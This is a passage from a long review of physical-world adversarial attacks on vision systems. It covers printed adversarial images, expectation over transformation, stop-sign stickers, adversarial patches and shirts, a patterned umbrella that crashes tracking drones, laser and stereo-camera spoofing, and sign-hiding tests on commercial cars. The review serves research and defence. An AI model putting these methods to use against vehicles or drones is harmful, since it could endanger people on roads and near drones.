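| Basic iterative | 2 | 74.5% | 28.4% | 70.7% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
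| Least-likely class | 8 | 78.4% | 0.0% | 76.5% | 69.6% | 86.3% |
| Least-likely class | 4 | 80.4% | 9.8% | 76.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |
| Least-likely class | 2 | 75.5% | 20.6% | 71.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% |

The fast method at ε = 16 worked best after the images were printed and photographed. The network classified 79.8% of the clean photos correctly but only 36.4% of the adversarial ones, about the same as its accuracy on the adversarial image files. One in eight of the successful attacks failed once photographed, but about as many adversarial images that the network had classified correctly as files were misclassified as photos.

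The least-likely-class method at ε = 16 reduced the network's accuracy to 1.0% on image files. When the same images were printed and photographed, accuracy rose to 60.0%, not far below the 71.1% for photos of clean images. At every ε tested, this method reduced accuracy more than the other two methods did on files, but less than they did on photos.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods exploit subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. This is plausible, since an iterative attack can produce a combination of pixel values that works only if nearly all of them are preserved. The fast method takes a single step, so its perturbations depend less on such exact combinations.

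But even at the same ε, the attacks change the picture by different total amounts, because the iterative methods change some pixel values by less than ε. A blog post, *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* (2016), notes that the fast method's images are the most visibly different from the originals. Some of their durability may come from this larger total change. To test this, the researchers would have had to compare attacks of equal L2 size as well as equal L∞ size.

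An attacker cares about how many photos are misclassified, and by that measure the fast method was clearly better than the basic iterative method only at ε = 16. At ε = 8, the network's accuracy on photos was 49.0% under the fast method and 51.0% under the iterative one, and at ε = 4 the iterative method did slightly better. The iterative method had more successes before the images were printed and photographed, but it also lost more of them in the process.

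### How firm the figures are

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that an attacker using the fast method at ε = 16 could expect the network to misclassify about two-thirds of the images, and to leave the true category out of its top five for about a third. These figures are correct as total error rates, but they include errors that the attack didn't cause, since the network also misclassified a fifth of the clean photos in that sample. The perturbation itself lowered top-1 accuracy by 43 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by 24 points, from 91.9% to 67.7%.

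The samples are small too. The percentages for the fast method at ε = 16 fit 79 and 36 correct answers out of 99 usable photos. For a proportion p measured on n pictures, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.364 × 0.636/99) ≈ 0.048

or about five percentage points. With a different draw of pictures, the 36.4% could easily have been 30% or 43%.

Small differences between rows of the table mean little, because accuracy depended on which 102 pictures were drawn. The network was the same in every row, yet its accuracy on clean files ranged from 71.6% to 85.3%. The sample for the fast method at ε = 16 happened to be the easiest. Averaged over all twelve samples, accuracy was about 77% on clean files and 72% on clean photos, so printing and photographing lowered accuracy by about five points without any attack.

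Comparisons within a row are safer, because the clean and adversarial photos show the same pictures. A fall of 43 points is far more than chance would produce. But with the least-likely-class method at ε = 4, the network got only one more of the 99 pictures wrong in the adversarial photos than in the clean ones, although the same attack had almost completely defeated it on digital files.

The result for the same method at ε = 16 is harder to judge. Accuracy fell by 11 points, or ten pictures out of 90, but the published totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. Chance is a very unlikely explanation if ten correct answers became wrong and no wrong ones became correct, but it could explain the fall if 25 became wrong and 15 became correct.

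Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on a much smaller scale in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They printed six ImageNet pictures on a colour laser printer, photographed them with an iPhone 13 Pro and gave them to a different classifier, ResNet-50. It classified five of the six clean pictures correctly, both as files and as photos. Under PGD, the iterative attack with a random start, it classified none of the altered files correctly at any budget, but it classified three of the six photos correctly at ε = 2, 4 and 8, and two at ε = 16. Under the fast method at ε = 16, it classified two correctly in both forms. As in the 2016 experiment, printing and photographing undid the attack for some pictures but not all. Six pictures are far too few to rank the attacks.

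### Whether the chosen mistake survives

The least-likely-class method tries to make the network give one particular wrong answer, but Kurakin and colleagues measured only whether the network's answer was correct. *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* suggests that the photos probably still led the network to the same mistake as the files.

In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019) repeated this kind of attack on Inception v3 with 102 ImageNet pictures, a Canon inkjet printer and an iPhone 6s. They set ε to 30, nearly twice the largest budget in the 2016 photo tests, and aimed each picture at its least likely category. The network put all of the altered files in their target categories, but none of the photos of the printed versions. It classified 69% of the adversarial photos correctly, compared with 97% of the clean ones, and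 put the rest in wrong categories other than the target. Raising ε to 70 lowered the accuracy to 45%, but the network still chose the target category for only 1% of the photos.

The 2016 method would therefore have helped an attacker cause some mistakes, but it would have been very little help in making a robot mistake a dog for an airplane. Jan and colleagues didn't test the fast method, which doesn't aim at a particular category.

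### Pictures selected in advance

Selecting pictures in advance should help the attacker. With the fast method it did, and with the iterative methods it backfired. At ε = 16 the results were:

| Attack | Destruction rate, random sample | Destruction rate, prefiltered sample | Accuracy on clean photos, prefiltered sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12.5% | 5.1% | 81.8% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 60.0% | 93.3% |
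| Least-likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% | 95.8% |

In the prefiltered samples, every adversarial file had fooled the network, so the destruction rate equals the network's accuracy on the adversarial photos. For the fast method, that accuracy was 5.1%, or five photos out of 99. This was the most successful attack in the study, and it matches a realistic threat because an attacker who can choose what to print will choose an image that already fools the network.

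The iterative methods caused fewer total errors on the selected pictures than on random ones. The share of photos misclassified fell from 51% to 40% for the basic iterative method and from 40% to 12.5% for the least-likely-class method. At ε = 2, the network classified photos of the least-likely-class images slightly more accurately (93.1%) than photos of the clean originals (92.2%).

Kurakin and colleagues had not expected this. They infer that the iterative methods often reach very high confidence by making subtle, coordinated changes to many pixels, and that photographing the image disrupts this coordination. If so, an attacker who keeps only the images misclassified with the highest confidence is selecting those least likely to fool the model once photographed.

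The selection of pictures may explain part of the difference. At ε = 16, the fast method pushed the true category out of the network's top five for only 41% of random pictures, so the pictures that passed the filter may have been ones the network was already close to misclassifying. The clean photos support this, because the network misclassified nearly a fifth of them after classifying all the same pictures correctly as files. The least-likely-class method pushed the true category out of the top five for 99% of random pictures, so the filter can have removed few pictures beyond those the network misclassified when clean, and the remaining pictures were mostly easy to recognise. The network is more likely to recover the right answer from a photo of an easy picture. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the fragility of confident errors, and both may contribute.

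### Which part of the process does the damage

Printing and photographing an image alters it in many ways at once. To study some of these changes separately, Kurakin and colleagues applied simple transformations to image files on a computer: changes of brightness and contrast, blur, random noise and JPEG compression. Because they didn't have to print or photograph anything, they could use the same 1,000 images in every test, which makes these results less subject to chance than those from the photos.

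At ε = 16, changing brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the successful adversarial images made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and less than 20% of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. None of the transformations destroyed every adversarial example. Images made with the fast method were again the most durable, and those made with the least-likely-class method were the least.

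Brightening a picture does little harm to a perturbation because it adds about the same amount to every pixel value, which preserves the small differences that make up the perturbation. Blur replaces each value with an average of its surroundings. If a perturbation adds 16 to one pixel and subtracts 16 from its neighbour, averaging the two cancels the change, but if it adds 16 to a whole patch, the middle of the patch keeps the change. JPEG compression also tends to remove the finest parts of a perturbation because it stores fine detail less precisely than broad areas.

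Noise disrupted the attacks more than changes in brightness did, which is puzzling because random noise mostly cancels out in a weighted sum of pixel values and so should leave an attack nearly intact. The result suggests that the adversarial images depend on something more easily disrupted than a simple sum, which fits the explanation that iterative attacks adjust pixels in relation to one another.

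Destruction rates were usually higher by the top-5 measure than by the top-1 measure. To undo a top-5 attack, the transformation only has to bring the true category back into the first five, rather than to first place. The pattern also held for the photos. For random pictures under the fast method at ε = 16, the destruction rate was 12.5% by the top-1 measure and 40.0% by the top-5 measure.

These tests don't show how much blur or noise the Ricoh printer and the Nexus phone added. Jan and colleagues give a rough idea of the total distortion from their own equipment. They printed and photographed 30 pictures and found a mean squared difference of 1,789 from the original files. The square root of that figure is about 42, so the typical pixel value moved by about 42 levels, assuming a scale of 0 to 255. That is more than two and a half times the largest perturbation in the 2016 photo tests.

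So a perturbation can survive a distortion much larger than itself. Part of the distortion is presumably an overall shift in brightness and colour, which does little to weaken an attack. Much of the rest is unrelated to the directions the network is sensitive to.

### A phone app with a different model

In all the photo tests, the attacker had full access to the network. Kurakin and colleagues added a demonstration without that access some months after first posting the paper in July 2016. They computed adversarial images on Inception v3 as before, printed them, and pointed a phone at the prints. The phone ran an open-source demo app from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. The app classifies what the camera sees in real time and displays its top answers.

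The app recognised a clean print of a washing machine as a "washer" but misclassified prints of the same picture with perturbations of ε = 4 and ε = 8. The researchers tried several pictures, posted a video, and repeated the demonstration live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking contest.

The test with the phone app was in one respect harder than the main experiment. It had no QR codes for straightening and cropping the picture, so the network received ordinary camera frames from a hand-held phone. The attack also had to transfer to a different model. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the app did not run the model for which the researchers had computed the images.

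The app's model was probably similar to the one used to make the images. According to TensorFlow, the app used "the Google Inception model", so the attack transferred between two models in the same family, which are likely to share more weaknesses than unrelated models. The researchers also didn't report how many prints they tried or how many failed. The demonstration proves that a printed image can fool a model that the attacker didn't use to make it, but a few prints aren't enough to determine how often that happens.

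### Claims and predictions

Kurakin and colleagues presented the work in 2017 at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They claimed only that a significant fraction of adversarial images made for a network still fool it through a camera, so physical adversarial examples are possible. They regarded their success rates as a lower bound, because an attacker who accounted for the camera when computing the perturbation should do better.

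The network in the 2016 experiment received single pictures, already cropped and squared up, and only had to name what was in them. The researchers didn't claim to have fooled a robot, a car or a surveillance system. A car's vision system has to find an object in a whole scene, from a changing distance, in many frames a second. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* soon questioned whether the result applied to such systems. Its experiments suggest that changing the distance between camera and object severely disrupts most attacks.

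Others drew larger conclusions at once. Krakovna (2017) reported on that year's conference for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, she wrote that adversarial perturbations "now work in physical form". She thought this, together with new attacks on software that divides a scene into objects, had disturbing implications for self-driving cars, which might fail to recognise pedestrians. That was a fair warning about where the research might lead, but the printed photographs alone were weak evidence for it.

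Kurakin and colleagues ended with four predictions, one of which was that attacks would use objects other than printed pictures. Within months, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used road signs in such attacks, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*.

The 2016 researchers also expected attacks to succeed more often if they modelled the printer and camera in advance. Later tests confirmed this by a wide margin, so the 2016 figures were indeed a lower bound. In a test by Jan and colleagues at ε = 30, an attack without this modelling never hit its target on paper, while one with it did so on 91% of photos. Xu and colleagues used the actual printer and camera, printing and photographing the picture again after every step of the calculation. At ε = 4, this lowered the number of photos that their network classified correctly from three out of six to none.

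The 2016 prediction that physical attacks would be possible without access to the model has also held up, though the attacker loses some control over the result. Jan and colleagues made improved prints to fool Inception v3, then gave photos of them to three other networks. The networks' top answer was the attacker's chosen wrong one for 35% to 54% of the photos and the correct one for 1% or fewer.

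The prediction about other kinds of systems, such as agents that learn by trial and error, came true mainly for digital attacks. Jan and colleagues list three 2017 papers on attacks against such agents, but note that most work of this period still assumed the attacker could feed altered images directly into the network.

Researchers hoped for effective defences, but eight years after the experiment, Xu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a computationally efficient one that was in wide use. They reported that the defences that do work typically require at least ten times as much computation to train or run a model.

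## Objects designed to fool a camera from many positions

A car approaching a stop sign photographs it from many distances and angles, whereas the camera in the 2016 experiment photographed each printed sheet from roughly straight in front. Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth, of the University of Illinois, based an objection on this difference in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They argued that if an altered sign fools the car only from some distances, the car will recognise it from the others, and a simple majority vote over recent frames will give the right answer.

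### How distance weakens a printed perturbation

The objection has a sound basis in geometry. An object w metres wide at a distance of Z metres appears f · w / Z pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a stop sign 76 centimetres wide is 152 pixels wide at 5 metres and about 25 at 30 metres. A detail one pixel wide at 5 metres is a sixth of a pixel wide at 30 metres, so the camera blends it with its surroundings.

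The Illinois researchers attacked YOLO, a detector, which has to locate objects in a scene as well as name them. They computed adversarial versions of 100 stop-sign photos, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They allowed much larger changes than Kurakin and colleagues had, with an ε of 51 out of 255 for the fast method. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found the sign in 65% of the photos of clean prints, but in only 29% of the photos of prints altered with the iterative method. At 1.5 metres the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect.

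That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because YOLO missed most of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few detections left to prevent. One attack grew stronger with distance. At half a metre, detection was 47% for images computed with the fast method against a traffic-sign classifier and 67% for clean prints. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 7% and 30%. The researchers attribute this to the coarser pattern of those perturbations, which shows up better from a distance.

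They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames a second. YOLO labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. The researchers attributed even these errors to low resolution and the detector's ordinary mistakes.

This was good evidence against the attacks of the time, which did not account for distance or angle. The researchers left open whether someone could build an example that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be only "a curiosity with little practical impact".

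### Computing one perturbation for many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such an example. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), brings the changes of viewpoint into the calculation. The attacker looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

E_{t∼T}[ log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

Here x is the attacker's starting point, which is the list of pixel values for a flat picture and the texture, or surface colour pattern, for a solid object. The transformation t turns x′ into the image that reaches the classifier, for instance by rotating it, moving it away and dimming the light. T is the range of transformations, each with a probability, under which the attacker wants the example to keep fooling the classifier, and E_{t∼T} is the average over that range.

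The first term inside the brackets increases with the classifier's confidence in the category the attacker has chosen. Because the term is a logarithm, views in which the attack fails weigh heavily. A view in which the classifier gives the target category a probability of 90% contributes −0.1 to the average, while one in which it gives 0.1% contributes −6.9. The attacker can therefore raise the average more by improving the views where the attack fails than by refining those where it already works.

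The second term penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. EOT measures the change after the transformation, as it would look to someone viewing the object. The weight λ sets how much confidence the attacker will give up to keep the change small.

Nobody can compute an average over infinitely many views, so EOT samples. At each step the program draws k transformations at random, works out the gradient for each view and averages them. Leaving out the penalty, the estimate is

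g ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇_{x′} log P(y_target | tᵢ(x′))

The program moves x′ a little in this direction, draws new transformations and repeats. If darkening one spot on the surface would help the attack strongly in one view and hurt it equally in another, the two slopes cancel and the spot stays as it is. But a spot where a change helps a little in every view keeps changing. Over many steps, fragile pixel patterns that work only from a single viewpoint average out of the perturbation.

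For a solid object, the program also has to calculate how each point of the texture affects each pixel of the final image. For a fixed pose, every image pixel is a weighted mixture of texture values plus a constant, so the rendering is t(x) = Mx + b, where x is the texture, M is a table of weights and b holds the constants. Multiplying the slopes for the image pixels by the transpose of M gives the slopes for the texture. Computing a new M and b for every pose takes a lot of computation, so Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views and replaced as few as eight at each step.

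They attacked Inception v3 with full access to the model and picked the target categories at random. For flat images, they used 1,000 ImageNet photos and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. For simulated objects, they used ten 3D computer models with 20 targets apiece and tested each in 100 poses. For the physical test, they used a turtle and a baseball made on a commercial colour 3D printer and took 100 photos of each from different positions.

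| Test | Chosen wrong category | Another wrong category | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pictures, simulated | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Solid objects, simulated | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it did not give the attacker's chosen answer for an altered print, it often gave a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The turtle is a much stronger result than a misread printout, because the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer when it was shown the turtle from most sides.

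The turtle is stronger evidence against the Illinois objection on angle than on distance. The calculation covered every rotation, and lighting from half to twice the normal brightness, but it varied the distance to the camera only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. The Illinois tests covered a factor of three, and a car approaching a sign covers far more. Athalye and colleagues found that an example generally needs a larger perturbation to survive a wider range of transformations, and that no example exists if the range is wide enough.

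Three of the four Illinois researchers soon made physical objects that did fool a detector, as reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They called this surprising because a detector has to find its own box around an object and places it imprecisely, which should disrupt the pattern. The objects also needed large perturbations.

### A faint change everywhere or a strong change in one place

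An attacker who needs a larger perturbation can raise the limit on how much every pixel may change, or remove the limit for a small area. If a model's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, a limit of ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale lets the attacker move every value by 16 in the harmful direction. Without a limit, the attacker can move a value all the way to 0 or 255, which is about 127 levels on average if the values are spread evenly. If the weights are similar across the picture, changing one-eighth of it without a limit therefore moves the score about as far as changing all of it by 16.

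The strong change has further advantages in the physical world. Blocks of black and white survive blur and poor colour printing that would erase a difference of 16 levels. An attacker can also put a sticker on a road sign, but can't add a faint pattern to the sky behind it. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who reviewed more than a hundred studies in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World: A Survey*, note that for such reasons most physical attacks now use patch-like perturbations instead of noise-like ones.

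What the attacker gives up is invisibility. People can see the pattern, so it has to look like something else.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames that covered about 6.5% of the picture. They collected several photos of the attacker's face and looked for one set of colours that worked on all of them, so that small head movements would not spoil the attack. They added a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera tends to lose, and another for colours the printer could not produce. For a pixel colour c and a set P of printable colours, the second penalty is the product of the distances |c − p| over every p in P, so it is zero when c is printable and grows as c moves away from all the colours in P.

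The face recognition system identified one male researcher wearing the frames as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images, but for some other pairings of wearer and target the rate was only about 16%. The photos showed the face from the front, so this attack also avoided most of the difficulty of fooling a camera from different viewpoints.

Eykholt and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake a sign for a "Speed Limit 45" sign when viewed from a moving car. They photographed the sign from different distances and angles, added artificial variations, and computed a perturbation that worked across the whole set. They first calculated where changes to the sign would most affect the classifier, then confined the perturbation to a few rectangles in those areas. They applied these as black and white stickers that a passer-by might take for vandalism.

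In the laboratory, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer for all photos of a stop sign with black and white stickers, taken from a range of distances and angles. Stickers shaped to resemble graffiti succeeded in two-thirds of the photos. In the drive-by test, filmed from a car heading towards the sign, the black and white stickers succeeded in 84.8% of the frames tested. At that rate, a majority vote over frames does not prevent the attack, because most frames produce the attacker's chosen answer.

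The result is well known but narrow. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves on a small set of American signs, and they cropped the sign out of each frame before classifying it, so the system never had to find the sign in the scene. Athalye and colleagues also object that the method needs many photographs of each object and does not clearly extend to solid shapes. The drive-by test refutes the claim that movement alone protects a classifier, but it does not show whether movement protects a detector.

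With stickers and spectacles, the attacker still has to compute a pattern for a particular sign or face. Brown and colleagues removed that requirement in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), using EOT. They averaged over photos as well as transformations, and maximised

E_{x,t,l}[ log P(y_target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A pastes the patch p into the photo x at location l after the transformation t. Since the scene changes at every step, the patch cannot rely on anything in it. A banana on a table, which a classifier labelled "banana" with 97% confidence, became a "toaster" with 99% confidence when the researchers laid the printed patch beside it. An attacker could print such a patch without knowing where anyone will use it. The banana was still in full view, though. A classifier of this kind has to give one main answer for the whole picture, and the patch resembled a toaster more strongly than the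 banana resembled a banana. Fooling a detector, which can report the banana and the toaster separately, takes something else.

To hide a person from a detector, the pattern has to lower the score for "person" in every box the detector might draw around them. Clothing also creases as its wearer moves. To account for this in *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Kaidi Xu, Gaoyuan Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed someone walking in it and tracked how the squares shifted. They then added these distortions to the transformations in EOT. The resulting shirt hid its wearer from the detector YOLOv2 in 57% of cases in the physical test and 74% in the digital one. An earlier method, which treated the pattern as a rigid sheet, had a success rate of 18%. An intruder would need the shirt to work in nearly every frame, because a single detection can raise an alarm.

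A flat patch also disappears from view when the camera moves to the other side. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zheng, 2024) avoids this by using a computed texture that covers the whole surface of a car and is designed to mislead systems that estimate distance from a single camera.

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, printed a pattern on an umbrella to attack drones that follow a person, according to the Centrum.cz news report *Dron sám vletí do člověka, stačí mu ukázat potištěný deštník* (in Czech). These drones track the person with a box in the camera image and try to keep the box at a constant size. The pattern makes the box shrink, the drone's software treats this as the person moving away, and the drone flies closer. When computing the pattern, the researchers accounted for the umbrella's curve and simulated the drone's approach.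 Without access to the drones' code, they made a HoverAir X1 crash in 80% of test flights and a DJI Neo in 60%. A DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed, but it came close enough for them to catch it in a net.

They also asked 200 people how suspicious the attack would look. About 79% saw nothing odd in an umbrella on a dry day, and fewer than 6% found the printed pattern suspicious.

### Light and lasers

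An attacker can change what a camera records by projecting a pattern of light onto an object, which leaves nothing on the object afterwards. A pattern projected with an infrared laser can be invisible to people and still register on the camera. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) lists such projections among the known ways to make a detector report an object that does not exist.

An attacker can also shine light into the lens. *DoubleStar* describes an attack on drones and vehicles that avoid obstacles with a stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing the views from two lenses. Bright light reflects inside a lens and produces flare, a glowing shape in the image where there is no object. If flare appears in both images, the software can match the two shapes and compute a distance to an obstacle that isn't there.

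LiDAR, a sensor that many self-driving cars use alongside cameras, measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to return. Many pulses together give a cloud of points in space. An echo from an object 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds, so a false pulse that arrives after 100 nanoseconds places a point at 15 metres. *Cross-Modal Phantom* explains that an attacker with a laser strong enough to overpower the receiver can insert points of their own design, which the software then uses to identify objects. Because this attack corrupts the measurement, making the neural network more accurate would not by itself remove the false points.

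One remedy is to check each sensor against another. Duke University's *WARNING: Objects in Driverless Car Sensors May Be Closer Than They Appear* reports that researchers who attacked LiDAR in this way recommended stereo cameras as a check on it. Spencer Hallyburton, the study's lead author, said that no software had been sufficiently validated for deciding whether the two sensors agree or what to do when they don't. Cross-checking makes an attack harder, but stereo cameras have a weakness of their own, and *Cross-Modal Phantom* proposes spoofing the camera and the LiDAR together so that they agree on the same false object.

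### Why stripes defeat a stereo camera

Two cameras mounted side by side see the same object in slightly different places, and the nearer the object, the larger the shift. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the relation for a pair of aligned cameras:

Z = f · B / d

Z is the distance to the object, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras, and d is the shift, called the disparity. With f = 1,000 and the cameras 0.3 metres apart, a disparity of 30 pixels means the object is 10 metres away.

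The difficult part is finding d. For each pixel in the left image, the software searches along the same row of the right image for the place that looks most similar. It gives each possible disparity a cost C(x, d), which is low when the two places match well, and picks the lowest. On an ordinary surface one disparity fits better than the rest. On a surface that repeats every s pixels, *DepthVanish* (2025) points out, the costs repeat too:

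C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s), for every whole number n

Suppose the object 10 metres away has vertical stripes that repeat every 10 centimetres. In the image they repeat every 10 pixels, so disparities of 20, 30 and 40 pixels, which correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres, all match equally well. Nothing in the striped area of the images shows which distance is right.

Moving closer does not help. Stripes with a real spacing of p metres repeat every f · p / Z pixels, and putting this into the formula for distance gives a false reading of

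Z′ = Z · B / (B + n·p)

The focal length cancels, so the ratio of false to true distance depends only on the stripes and the spacing of the cameras. For a flat surface facing the cameras, a match that is one stripe off makes 20 metres look like 15, and 4 metres look like 3. This ambiguity remains as long as the cameras can resolve the stripes, whereas fine perturbations fail when the distance changes.

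Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida, working with two universities in Japan, tested several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models and found the weakness in all of them. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the work, which the team is due to present at the security conference ACM CCS in November 2026. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the vehicle behind it underestimated the distance to part of the surface by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. An attacker can also make an obstacle seem farther away, and a small, well-placed pattern can be enough to cause these errors.

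The university's account does not give the size or frequency of the errors, and other evidence suggests that plain repetition is not always enough. In a test reported in *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern 7 metres away produced a reading of 7.1 metres. The edges of a small patch match in only one place, and software that smooths its estimates across neighbouring pixels, as stereo systems commonly do, can spread the correct depth inwards from them. Repetition makes several matches look equally good, but an attacker also needs something to make the software choose a wrong one. *DepthVanish* therefore optimises the gaps between the repeated elements. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) likewise lists repeated blocks as only one of the three most important features of its patches, along with dense hollows and a lack of blur.

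Other attacks on stereo cameras don't use repetition. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers an object with a texture computed to give it the same apparent depth as its background, so that it blends into the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tampers with the camera instead of the scene. Placing a scratched glass cover over one of the two cameras in a commercial Intel RealSense unit, and a clean cover over the other, made part of the scene appear as a solid surface much closer than before. The paper also tested software that cleans up degraded images, and none of it removed the effect entirely.

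Unlike all the other designs, stripes occur without an attacker. Rampazzi gives fences as an example and calls this a safety problem for that reason. A user had already reported the problem on the forum of Luxonis, a maker of depth cameras. In the post, *Wrong depth estimation cased by repetitive patterns*, the user wrote that the grilles of a fridge and a door both appeared much closer to their robots than they were.

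The Florida team's defences address the matching step. The team changed conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid settling on a wrong match. They also modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns, because Rampazzi did not want to rely on training them with more and more striped examples. The team tested its approach in simulation and on a real vehicle at the university's test site.

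## From a wrong label to a wrong action in commercial systems

The drones flew into the patterned umbrella because their software translated a shrinking box in the image directly into forward flight. Most cars process a model's output further before acting on it, so an attack that fools the model can still fail at a later step.

When a car approaches a stop sign, a detector looks for objects in each camera frame, perhaps twenty a second. A tracker links the detections from frame to frame, so the system doesn't lose the sign when the detector misses it once. The software may also check the camera against a map or another sensor. Then a planning program or, in most cars on the road, a human driver decides whether to brake. An attacker who fools the detector for one frame gains nothing if the next frame corrects the error, and an attentive driver will stop at the sign whatever the dashboard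 shows.

Extra components also introduce faults. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they report that the weaknesses often lay in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, later models received data outside the range they could handle, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed this. But the researchers seldom broke a system at the first attempt, even when they knew every component and all of a model's parameters. Physical attacks on video were also unstable, coming close to the attacker's goal in some frames and missing it widely in others.

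### Four cars on a rooftop

Nearly all the attacks on road signs described so far were tested on research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried such attacks on four commercially available cars from 2023 or 2024, each from a different brand. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, which they call C1 to C4, but they name five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

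Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks, which aim to make the system miss a real sign. They chose the three published methods that had already hidden signs, using printed patterns and a camera, from models the attacker had no access to. The methods were SIB, FTE and RP2, which adapts the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues to detectors. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. They computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

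C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both. The researchers tested six patterns against each of these five functions, making 30 combinations. They ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. For each combination, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 miles per hour, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars showed unaltered signs in time on every run.

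| Attack | Success on unknown models in its original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two attacks worked, and both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Neither could hide the speed-limit sign from C2. FTE had the best prior record and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original tests, but it fooled none of the four cars.

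Three runs are too few to establish either a 100% or a 0% success rate. An attack that works 40% of the time has about a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding in all three runs, and one that works 60% of the time has the same chance of failing in all three. Wang and colleagues reply that each run already contains many chances for the result to change, and that earlier tests on cars consisted of a single attempt. Both points are fair. Their estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is less persuasive, because they add up the sales of all five candidate brands, though they tested only four, and assume that one model represents everything a brand sells.

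### One look at the sign can be enough

The poor results led Wang and colleagues to look for something in the cars that was undoing the attacks. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one to three seconds and then hid the sign. Up to a minute later, they drove the car past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit on the dashboard as they passed it, as if the sign were still there. C2 also kept a stop sign on display until it had passed the spot, while C1 retained neither sign.

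Ordinary trackers keep a missing object for about three seconds at most, so these cars were doing something different, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has driven past, however long that takes. The design makes sense for speed limits, which apply only from the sign onwards.

It also changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose the car has 30 separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the outcome of each chance is independent of the rest. An attacker covers a real stop sign with a pattern that hides it 95% of the time at each chance. A single detection would store the sign, so the pattern has to work all 30 times:

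0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

The sign stays hidden on only about 21% of approaches. Now suppose that someone puts up a poster that the detector mistakes for a stop sign just 5% of the time. One mistake stores the false sign, and the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

so the poster works on about 79% of approaches. By average success per frame, the pattern that hides the sign looks nineteen times as effective as the poster. To hide the sign on 90% of approaches, the attacker would need a pattern that works 99.65% of the time at each chance.

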